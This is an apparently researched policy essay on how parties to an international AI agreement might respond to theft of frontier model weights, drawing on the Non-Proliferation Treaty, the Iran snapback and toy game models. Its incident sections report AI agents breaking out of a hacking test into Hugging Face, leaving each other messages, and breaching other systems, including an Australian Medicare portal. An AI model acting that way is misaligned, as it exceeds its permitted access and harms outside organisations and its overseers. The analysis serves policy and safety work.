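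AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. A theft ends that time at once, so the signatories can more easily accept the loss of a model that defenders have already spent a year using to find and patch vulnerabilities than the loss of one its developer finished last week.

### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

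Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have tolerated India's bomb for decades. India refused to join, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. In May 1974 it tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had misused an import rather than stolen a design, but members without nuclear weapons still had to decide whether to keep forgoing them after an outsider had built one with members' help.

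They kept the treaty and tightened their export rules. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, and in 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group made most sales to countries without recognised nuclear weapons conditional on the buyer opening all its nuclear sites to inspectors. Countries also kept joining the treaty, including Italy and West Germany in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

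India tested again in May 1998. The United States imposed sanctions and lifted most of them within about three years. In September 2008, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the group's inspection rule, after India had agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

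No member left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over India's nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties and note that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Members could tolerate India's weapons partly because they threatened mainly China and Pakistan, so most members felt no less safe. India also had a good record of not selling its nuclear technology, and by 2008 the United States wanted it as a partner against China.

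Critics thought the exemption gave India the benefits of membership without the obligations. Daryl Kimball, who headed the Arms Control Association, called it a disaster for nonproliferation. Zia Mian and three colleagues had argued in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006) that imported reactor fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Ashley Tellis replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it was likely to want.

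Between 2008 and January 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of India's arsenal rose from 60–70 warheads to about 180. Its estimate for Pakistan, which got no exemption, rose from about 60 to about 170, so these totals don't show that the exemption made much difference.

India's 1974 test probably did more harm. It gave Pakistan a stronger reason to build its own bomb, and the treaty members, who had tolerated one nuclear state outside the treaty, ended up with two. Khan later sold the technology to treaty members, which helped some of them cheat.

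Scher and colleagues would not accept India as a model for superintelligence. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of a weapon that already exists, whereas their agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence even once. The comparison therefore works only for a stolen model well short of superintelligence. For such a model, the treaty members' response after 1974 seems worth copying, because they kept their own promises and made it harder for outsiders to buy nuclear supplies. Signatories should be slower to copy India's 2008 exemption, at least until the thief has let inspectors count its chips.

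### Do tolerated thefts add up?

Several thefts can be dangerous together even if each is tolerable alone. Each new holder of the weights might sell or publish them. If each had a 5% chance per year of doing so, one holder would have a 23% chance of leaking them within five years, but four holders would have a 64% chance of at least one leak. Thieves might also cooperate, with one supplying weights and another supplying chips or research secrets. The signatories should therefore judge each theft by the combined risk from all the holders.

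A freeze slows this accumulation because the signatories aren't building better models to steal. Once an outsider has the best permitted model, it gains little by stealing it again. In a race, each new model would be worth stealing. This is a good argument for leaving the limits alone after a theft.

Tolerating a theft may still encourage other states to attempt their own. In the repeated game, tolerating the first theft was worth more than responding to it by racing when the chance of theft was 10% a year under either policy. With the same payoffs, tolerance remains the better policy until it raises that chance to about 33%. These numbers are invented, and only the first theft does damage in the game. Repeated thefts would weaken the case for tolerance. Still, the signatories may be able to accept some extra risk of theft to save the agreement.

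India's case is only weak evidence that tolerating a new nuclear power encourages others to follow. Pakistan had started its weapons programme before India's first test, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The comparison is also imperfect because becoming a nuclear power took years of expensive work, while another state might copy a successful weight theft much more quickly. The signatories can keep their limits and still punish the thief, so accepting the loss doesn't have to look like approval.

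### A model that can do AI research

Accepting the loss is hardest to defend if the stolen model can do AI research, because the harm it could lead to is then not limited by its current abilities. Controls on training are not enough if the model is dangerous merely to run. Scher and colleagues say they are also not enough if it can automate much of AI development, because better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

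Whether the harm has a ceiling depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose the thief takes a year to double the efficiency of its methods. If each further doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, the thief completes three doublings in under four years and a fourth in a little over five. If each takes 30% less time than the one before, the doublings take 1 year, 0.7 years, 0.49 years and so on, and any number of them would fit within three years and four months. In practice this acceleration would eventually stop, but perhaps not before the model became dangerous.

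Nobody knows whether a thief's progress would speed up or slow down, but slowing down seems more likely for a thief with a few hundred chips, because experiments need chips. The signatories could investigate by giving a team a copy of the model and as many chips as they think the thief has, then measuring the team's progress. The MIRI draft allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, but it also restricts research into better training methods, so the experiment would need close supervision. It would also have to stop early, because a successful team would have done what the agreement is supposed to prevent.

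A stolen model might become more capable even without further training. Scher and colleagues note that someone could discover new ways of prompting an old model that greatly improve its performance. A test on the day of the theft could therefore underestimate the harm the thief can do a year later. Scher and colleagues' draft would have inspectors watch for such prompting discoveries, but its definition of frontier training methods leaves out prompting because prompting doesn't change the weights.

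### Lowering the limits instead

The September 2026 proposal calls for limits that can move down as well as up, and it would tighten them if outsiders' abilities jumped. For example, if a rogue group published a model above the permitted level, the authority in charge would reduce the number of chips any one organisation could hold.

The authority could also destroy the most capable permitted models. In the author's example, Model 8 is the best permitted model and is 20% more powerful than Model 7. If someone leaks a method that makes AI development 20% more efficient, the authority should strongly consider destroying Model 8's weights and making Model 7 the new maximum. The author admits that ability and efficiency don't trade off this neatly. The author would also begin a pause by destroying some existing models, including at least GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

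The same reasoning applies to weight theft. Suppose a potential violator was three years from building dangerous AI, and the stolen model cuts that to a year and a half. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the number of chips it has, halving the violator's chips restores the three years.

That assumption is probably too optimistic. Researchers still need time to think, and some experiments have to wait for others, so halving the chips may not double the time. Suppose the time is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the number of chips and a measures how much chips matter. To double the time, the authority must cut the number of chips to (1/2)^(1/a) of what it was.

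| Value of a | Effect of halving the chips | Chips left after restoring the breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time rises by 100% | 50% |
| 0.7 | Time rises by 62% | 37% |
| 0.5 | Time rises by 41% | 25% |
| 0.3 | Time rises by 23% | 10% |

The second row matches Plan A's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, if a theft halved breakout time, restoring it would require removing almost two-thirds of the chips.

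The authority might also have to keep lowering the minimum size of cluster it monitors. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, this threshold would have to fall by two-thirds each year for inspectors to remain equally sure of catching dangerous projects. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall below two after two years and below one after three. The researchers propose restricting research partly to avoid having to monitor ordinary computers.

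### Who do the lower limits bind?

The main difficulty with tightening the limits is that they don't bind the thief. Suppose each of the largest signatory projects is allowed 100,000 chips, and the thief has 1,000. Halving the signatories' limit would cut each project's advantage over the thief from 100:1 to 50:1 without changing the thief's breakout time. The signatories would also have fewer chips for finding vulnerabilities, and less spare capacity if they later had to resume development.

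Destroying the stolen model's original weights would be worse, because the thief would then have a model that the victims no longer had. The victims couldn't test what it can do or use it to defend themselves, so they should keep at least one well-guarded copy. Destroying stronger models that nobody has stolen makes more sense, since a thief that has broken in once may come back for them.

The September author recognises that destroying models can't set anyone back further than the best model already public. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was only about three months behind the best public closed ones, so destroying every better model would undo about three months of progress. When the gap is this small, destruction is less useful and a theft is easier to accept.

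Destroying models would also hurt some signatories more than others. In December 2026 the leading closed model was American and the leading open model was Chinese, so destroying every model above the open one would probably hurt American companies the most. The US government would want something in return. The US and China would also each worry that the other had kept copies of models it promised to destroy.

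A tightening rule could encourage theft. If the signatories promised to destroy their best models whenever an outsider stole one, a hostile state could deprive them of useful AI with a single theft, and it would be better off even if it never ran the stolen model.

Lower limits can still help, partly by reducing the number of targets. If ten sites hold frontier weights and each has a 2% chance of losing them in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 18%. With three sites, it falls to 6%. The signatories could get much of this reduction by storing the weights in fewer places, without destroying any models.

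Lower limits also help if the stolen model returns to a signatory's territory. A company or secret government project there could get a copy from the thief and train it on hidden chips. The copy would shorten that group's breakout time too, but inspectors and police could enforce the new limits against it. Scher and colleagues say the agreement might need to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold an uncompressed one-terabyte model. But the paper also warns that inspectors may find it quite difficult to locate clusters below 100 chips, so an even lower limit might mostly catch people who weren't trying to hide.

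The signatories can affect the thief directly by limiting what leaves their territory. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. If smugglers always obtained the same share of new chips, halving production would halve the thief's new supply. Scher and colleagues also suggest that signatories could, if necessary, stop outsiders from renting their chips or using their models online. These measures seem to target the thief better than a lower training limit would.

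### The thirty-day power

The MIRI draft would give the Director-General, who heads the technical body, an emergency power to tighten the limits at once for thirty days. This power covers the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The United States and China could each refuse to extend a change, so a lower limit that badly hurt either of them would probably lapse.

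After a theft, the Director-General could use the thirty-day power to stop new training while investigators found out how the thief got in. The technical body can also pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, and it can require owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing. But the thirty-day power doesn't cover destroying existing models, so the Council would probably have to amend the agreement first.

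Thirty days is enough to halt training, but probably not to move chips. The draft gives signatories 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all their larger clusters and move them to monitored sites. If the Director-General lowered the cluster limit from 16 to 8 in an emergency, the change could expire before most owners had complied.

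## What should be agreed before any theft happens?

A state deciding whether to steal a model will discount any response that it doesn't expect the signatories to carry out. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the same point about arms control in *After Detection—What?* (1961). He thought negotiators worried a great deal about how to catch violators and too little about what to do after catching one.

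Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, distinguished military responses that only restore the balance from those that go further. With a restorative response, the injured country returns to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by building the weapons it gave up. Iklé expected this to deter few cheats, since a cheat gains if nobody notices and breaks even otherwise. He summarized the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

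A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off, but the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would sustain such a response. He thought the public around the world forgets quickly, and that the injured country often has long-term plans that matter more than punishing something already done. The American waivers for Pakistan in the 1980s fit that prediction well.

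Iklé was writing about countries that break their own promises. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* is a later study of such countries that tries to answer his question using four cases: Germany under the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. An outsider that steals weights is in a better position than any of these countries, because it keeps the model even if the signatories catch it. If the signatories respond by racing, they hurt one another as well as the thief, so the thief may doubt that they will do it.

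Threats are easier to believe when carrying them out would do the signatories little harm. Roberts gives the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members must refuse to sell certain chemicals to countries outside it. He also warns that members of a large treaty lose interest in violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did little about North Korea, for example, and East Asian members did little about Iraq. Signatories far from the thief may be equally indifferent, which is a reason to specify in advance what each one must do.

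### Why a robbed signatory might keep quiet

The other signatories can't respond to a theft they don't know about, and the signatory that was robbed has reasons not to tell them. Reporting the theft would reveal that its security had failed, could bring penalties, and would make the others suspect it of helping the thief.

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of the likely delays in finding and disclosing a theft. In both, OpenAI's own models broke into other organisations' computers during internal work. Neither was a weight theft, but the company still had to find something embarrassing in its own systems and tell the people affected.

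OpenAI models taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, first on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, neither company knew whose models were responsible. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, the company's investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how serious this was.

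The news prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch suspects that OpenAI disclosed its part partly because Hugging Face had already gone public. Linch wants mandatory logging, incident reports and outside auditors.

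The Australian case took much longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using documents that the government gave parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
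| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI may have found the breach somewhat before 12 August, which is only the latest possible date for its record. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI then delayed telling the agency because it wanted to give a complete account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours later and spent several more days confirming the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

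After a weight theft, those 92 days would give the thief time for a lot of further training, since 1,000 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in about a month. OpenAI had already recorded the breach when the last 38 of those days began.

An agreement can set penalties so that signatories expect to lose less by reporting a theft than by hiding it. Suppose a signatory that reports a theft pays a penalty of 1, and one that hides it has a 25% chance of being found out. Hiding the theft carries the lower expected penalty unless the penalty for a hidden theft is at least 4. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, a penalty of 2 is enough.

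Employees are the people most likely to reveal a hidden theft. The MIRI draft would protect people who report violations, cancel any contract terms that forbid them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. If the agreement required signatories to report thefts, hiding one would be a violation, and these protections would cover an engineer who revealed it.

### Who investigates, and how fast?

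The MIRI draft sets deadlines for handling suspicions between signatories. Any signatory can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation. If the first signatory isn't satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Both countries have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

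Inspectors could therefore arrive on about the sixth day if everyone moved quickly. But the Council has no deadline and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratory. The thief isn't bound by these deadlines. The Council could ask an outsider for information, but the outsider could refuse.

The draft's inspection rules also suit hardware better than weights. While inspectors wait for access, officials from other signatories may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. That might catch someone removing chips, but it wouldn't stop anyone inside from editing the computer logs. Laboratories could make such edits detectable by sending the technical body a daily fingerprint of their logs, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes them. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the logs' contents.

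Investigators with intact logs could learn which account opened the weights, who approved the access, how fast the data left and whether someone had switched off an alarm beforehand, but probably not what an official had privately told the thief.

Even imperfect evidence might save the agreement. In an earlier example, a theft from well-guarded American laboratories left China only 28% confident that the United States would keep its limits, and China needed 50% to keep its own. Suppose investigators then find signs of a real break-in, which would turn up after 80% of real thefts and which a government that had helped the thief could fake 20% of the time. China's confidence would rise to about 60%, so it would keep its limits. If the government could fake the signs more than about 30% of the time, finding them wouldn't raise China's confidence to 50%.

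A full investigation takes longer than five days. After the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) worked with Hugging Face on the forensics, brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent assessment. It published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after admitting responsibility. OpenAI and Hugging Face were cooperating, and OpenAI could read its agents' written reasoning. Investigators of a weight theft would have no such record from the thief.

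OpenAI shared preliminary findings on 21 July, the day after it made the connection, to help other defenders. In the Medicare case, it took 29 days to send its first email. A theft clause should call for quick reports like the one on 21 July, even if some of what they contain later turns out to be wrong.

Joint forensic work would expose secrets too. An account of how a thief got in would also help the next thief, and it may reveal how a laboratory monitors its staff or how an intelligence agency traced the theft. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. Each country's intelligence services would therefore learn the weaknesses of the other's laboratories.

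The draft has stricter rules for training data, which inspectors see only under supervision. The same rules could work for a laboratory's logs, and the laboratory could withhold the most sensitive details until it had fixed the flaw.

The findings also have to convince people who don't trust the victim. Iklé wanted evidence that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". Roberts thinks Washington often failed to provide it. The Reagan administration couldn't persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, and the Clinton administration couldn't convince critics that a factory it bombed in Sudan had made weapons. Roberts adds that other governments may find arguing about evidence more convenient than acting on it. Including investigators from a country with no stake in the theft would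 weaken that excuse.

### Should the response be automatic?

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual mechanism, called snapback, to make sanctions credible. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions under Resolution 2231, but any country in the deal could report a serious breach by Iran. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a new resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but under snapback a veto could only block the resolution to keep them lifted.

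France, Britain and Germany reported a breach on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China argued that the three countries had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. A similar argument arose in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said it was no longer entitled to, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

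Russia and China still dispute the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025. By September 2026, they were opposing a push to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed an extension of the mandate of the committee's panel of experts, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted in favour. Russia holds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the issue (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Both countries also revived their claim that all UN measures on Iran had ended under the 2015 deal (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

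Snapback therefore kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but not from blocking the monitoring of them. Signatories to an AI agreement could partly avoid this problem by choosing automatic penalties that each can apply by itself, such as stopping its own companies' chip sales. They would also have to agree exactly who can trigger the penalties and on what evidence.

Finke describes a related difficulty with conditions for relaxing an agreement. Conditions that everyone can verify tend to track the real danger less accurately, and Finke would put accuracy first. A theft clause should probably put verifiability first, because signatories would have days to act, not years. A trigger based on whether an outsider has a dangerous model would be close to what signatories care about, but they could argue for months over whether it had been met. Whether a signatory has reported a theft is easy to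 check, but such a trigger would be easy to abuse. A more useful trigger would be a finding by the investigators that a complete copy had left the laboratory, or that a suspicious service had reacted to the owner's secret passphrase.

A government can know that a theft has happened without knowing who did it. Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and the culprit was neither a foreign government nor a criminal gang. If a government had retaliated against one of its usual suspects the next day, it would have hit the wrong target.

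How sure the signatories need to be about who the thief is depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a response brings benefit B if they have named the right thief and does harm H if they haven't. The response is worth making when their confidence is above H/(B + H). The numbers in the table are invented.

| Response | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chip sales to the suspect for 90 days | 4 | 1 | 20% |
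| Freeze the suspect's foreign assets | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Destroy a data centre | 5 | 45 | 90% |

Given these numbers, a temporary stop to chip sales is a good candidate for an automatic response. Asset freezes and anything under the MIRI draft's article on force should require a decision at the time.

The signatories' own limits need a different default. It is safer to keep them in place unless the signatories agree to change them. Under the Iran deal, one country's complaint could restore sanctions. If one country's report of a theft could similarly end the limits on AI development, the rule would invite false reports. The 1936 naval treaty at least required the parties to consult each other before departing from its limits.

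### What the robbed signatory would owe

The agreement could set a minimum level of security for anyone who holds frontier weights. RAND's existing scale could define that minimum, but requiring level 4 would immediately put the leading laboratories in breach, since they are at about level 3. Signatories could phase the standard in, or allow frontier weights only at the few sites that already met it. They could also require laboratories to encrypt models that nobody is using. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible.

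The agreement could also fine a signatory whose carelessness led to a theft. In the earlier game, tolerating a theft deterred lax security only if the gain from lax security was at most 0.57, whereas racing for good deterred gains of up to 1.14. A fine could close this gap without any racing. Lax security led to a theft in 30% of periods, and a fine paid in the next period counts for 80% as much as one paid today, so a fine of about 2.4 would add 0.57 to the expected loss from lax security. If investigators could prove negligence only half the time, the fine would have to be about 4.8.

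Collecting the fine is harder. After a theft with L = 1, keeping the agreement was worth 10 and breaking it was worth 9, so a signatory would rather break the agreement than pay a fine of more than 1. The signatories could solve this by paying deposits when they join. A negligent signatory would lose its deposit even if it later left. Governments could also fine the companies under domestic law, since a company can't withdraw from a treaty.

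Heavy penalties for negligence also give a robbed signatory more reason to hide the theft. After the Medicare breach, an Australian inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The prospect of charges may make companies more careful, but it may also lead their lawyers to tell them to say less. Signatories could reduce this conflict by inspecting security regularly and imposing fines for any failures they find, so that most of the punishment for carelessness doesn't depend on anyone reporting a theft.

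The agreement could also require the robbed signatory to help the others defend themselves. The signatory could tell them which software flaws the stolen model can find, what hardware the model needs and how well it did on tests of weapons knowledge. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in July. It told the software's maker about the flaws its models had used and gave Hugging Face's defenders special access to its models. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and requires its members to help a country that suffers a chemical attack.

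The other signatories would learn most by using the model themselves. The MIRI draft lets them do this only if the owner agrees, so a theft clause would need an exception to that rule. The owner would reasonably worry that a rival might distil the model while claiming to defend itself. To reduce that risk, the owner could run the model on its own chips to search the other signatories' software for flaws, and give them only the flaws it finds. The secret passphrase needs even more protection, because a thief that learned it could train the model to stop reacting to it.

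### A sketch of a theft clause

The following clause combines these options. No treaty contains it, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

1. A signatory that suspects a theft tells the others within 24 hours, through an office that people staff day and night, and corrects the details later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI spent up to 29 days preparing a fuller account, and the warning then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

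2. The owner immediately preserves its logs and stops moving copies of the weights. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after July. Staff who receive its most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

3. All signatories start patching, and the owner uses its copy of the model to search for flaws in their software. The best evidence for hurrying is the WannaCry attack, which hit systems whose owners had been given two months to install a patch.

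4. Investigators enter the laboratory within 24 hours, without a Council vote. They include at least one person from a country with no stake in the theft. They report first impressions after five days and a full account after about 40. The 24 hours and the five days come from the MIRI draft, and the 40 days from OpenAI's July investigation. The United States and China would both dislike losing their veto, but if they kept it, a signatory that had helped the thief could block the investigation.

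5. The theft gives nobody the right to exceed the limits or leave early. Only the Council can change them. This step is based on game theory with invented numbers, in which an agreement that ended at the first theft had a 35% chance of lasting ten periods.

6. Once the investigators name a probable thief, every signatory stops supplying it with chips. The ban lapses after 90 days unless the investigators confirm their finding, in which case it continues until the Council agrees to lift it. The Iran deal is evidence that penalties can start this way despite a divided Council, and also that the losing side may refuse to recognise them.

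7. A signatory that was negligent loses part of its deposit, and one that hid a theft loses all of it. The sums depend on how likely the others are to discover a hidden theft, which nobody can estimate well yet.

8. Once a year, without warning, the technical body sends each signatory a false report of a theft and times the reply. A single test message to the Australian inbox would have shown that staff could take a day and a half to open an urgent warning.
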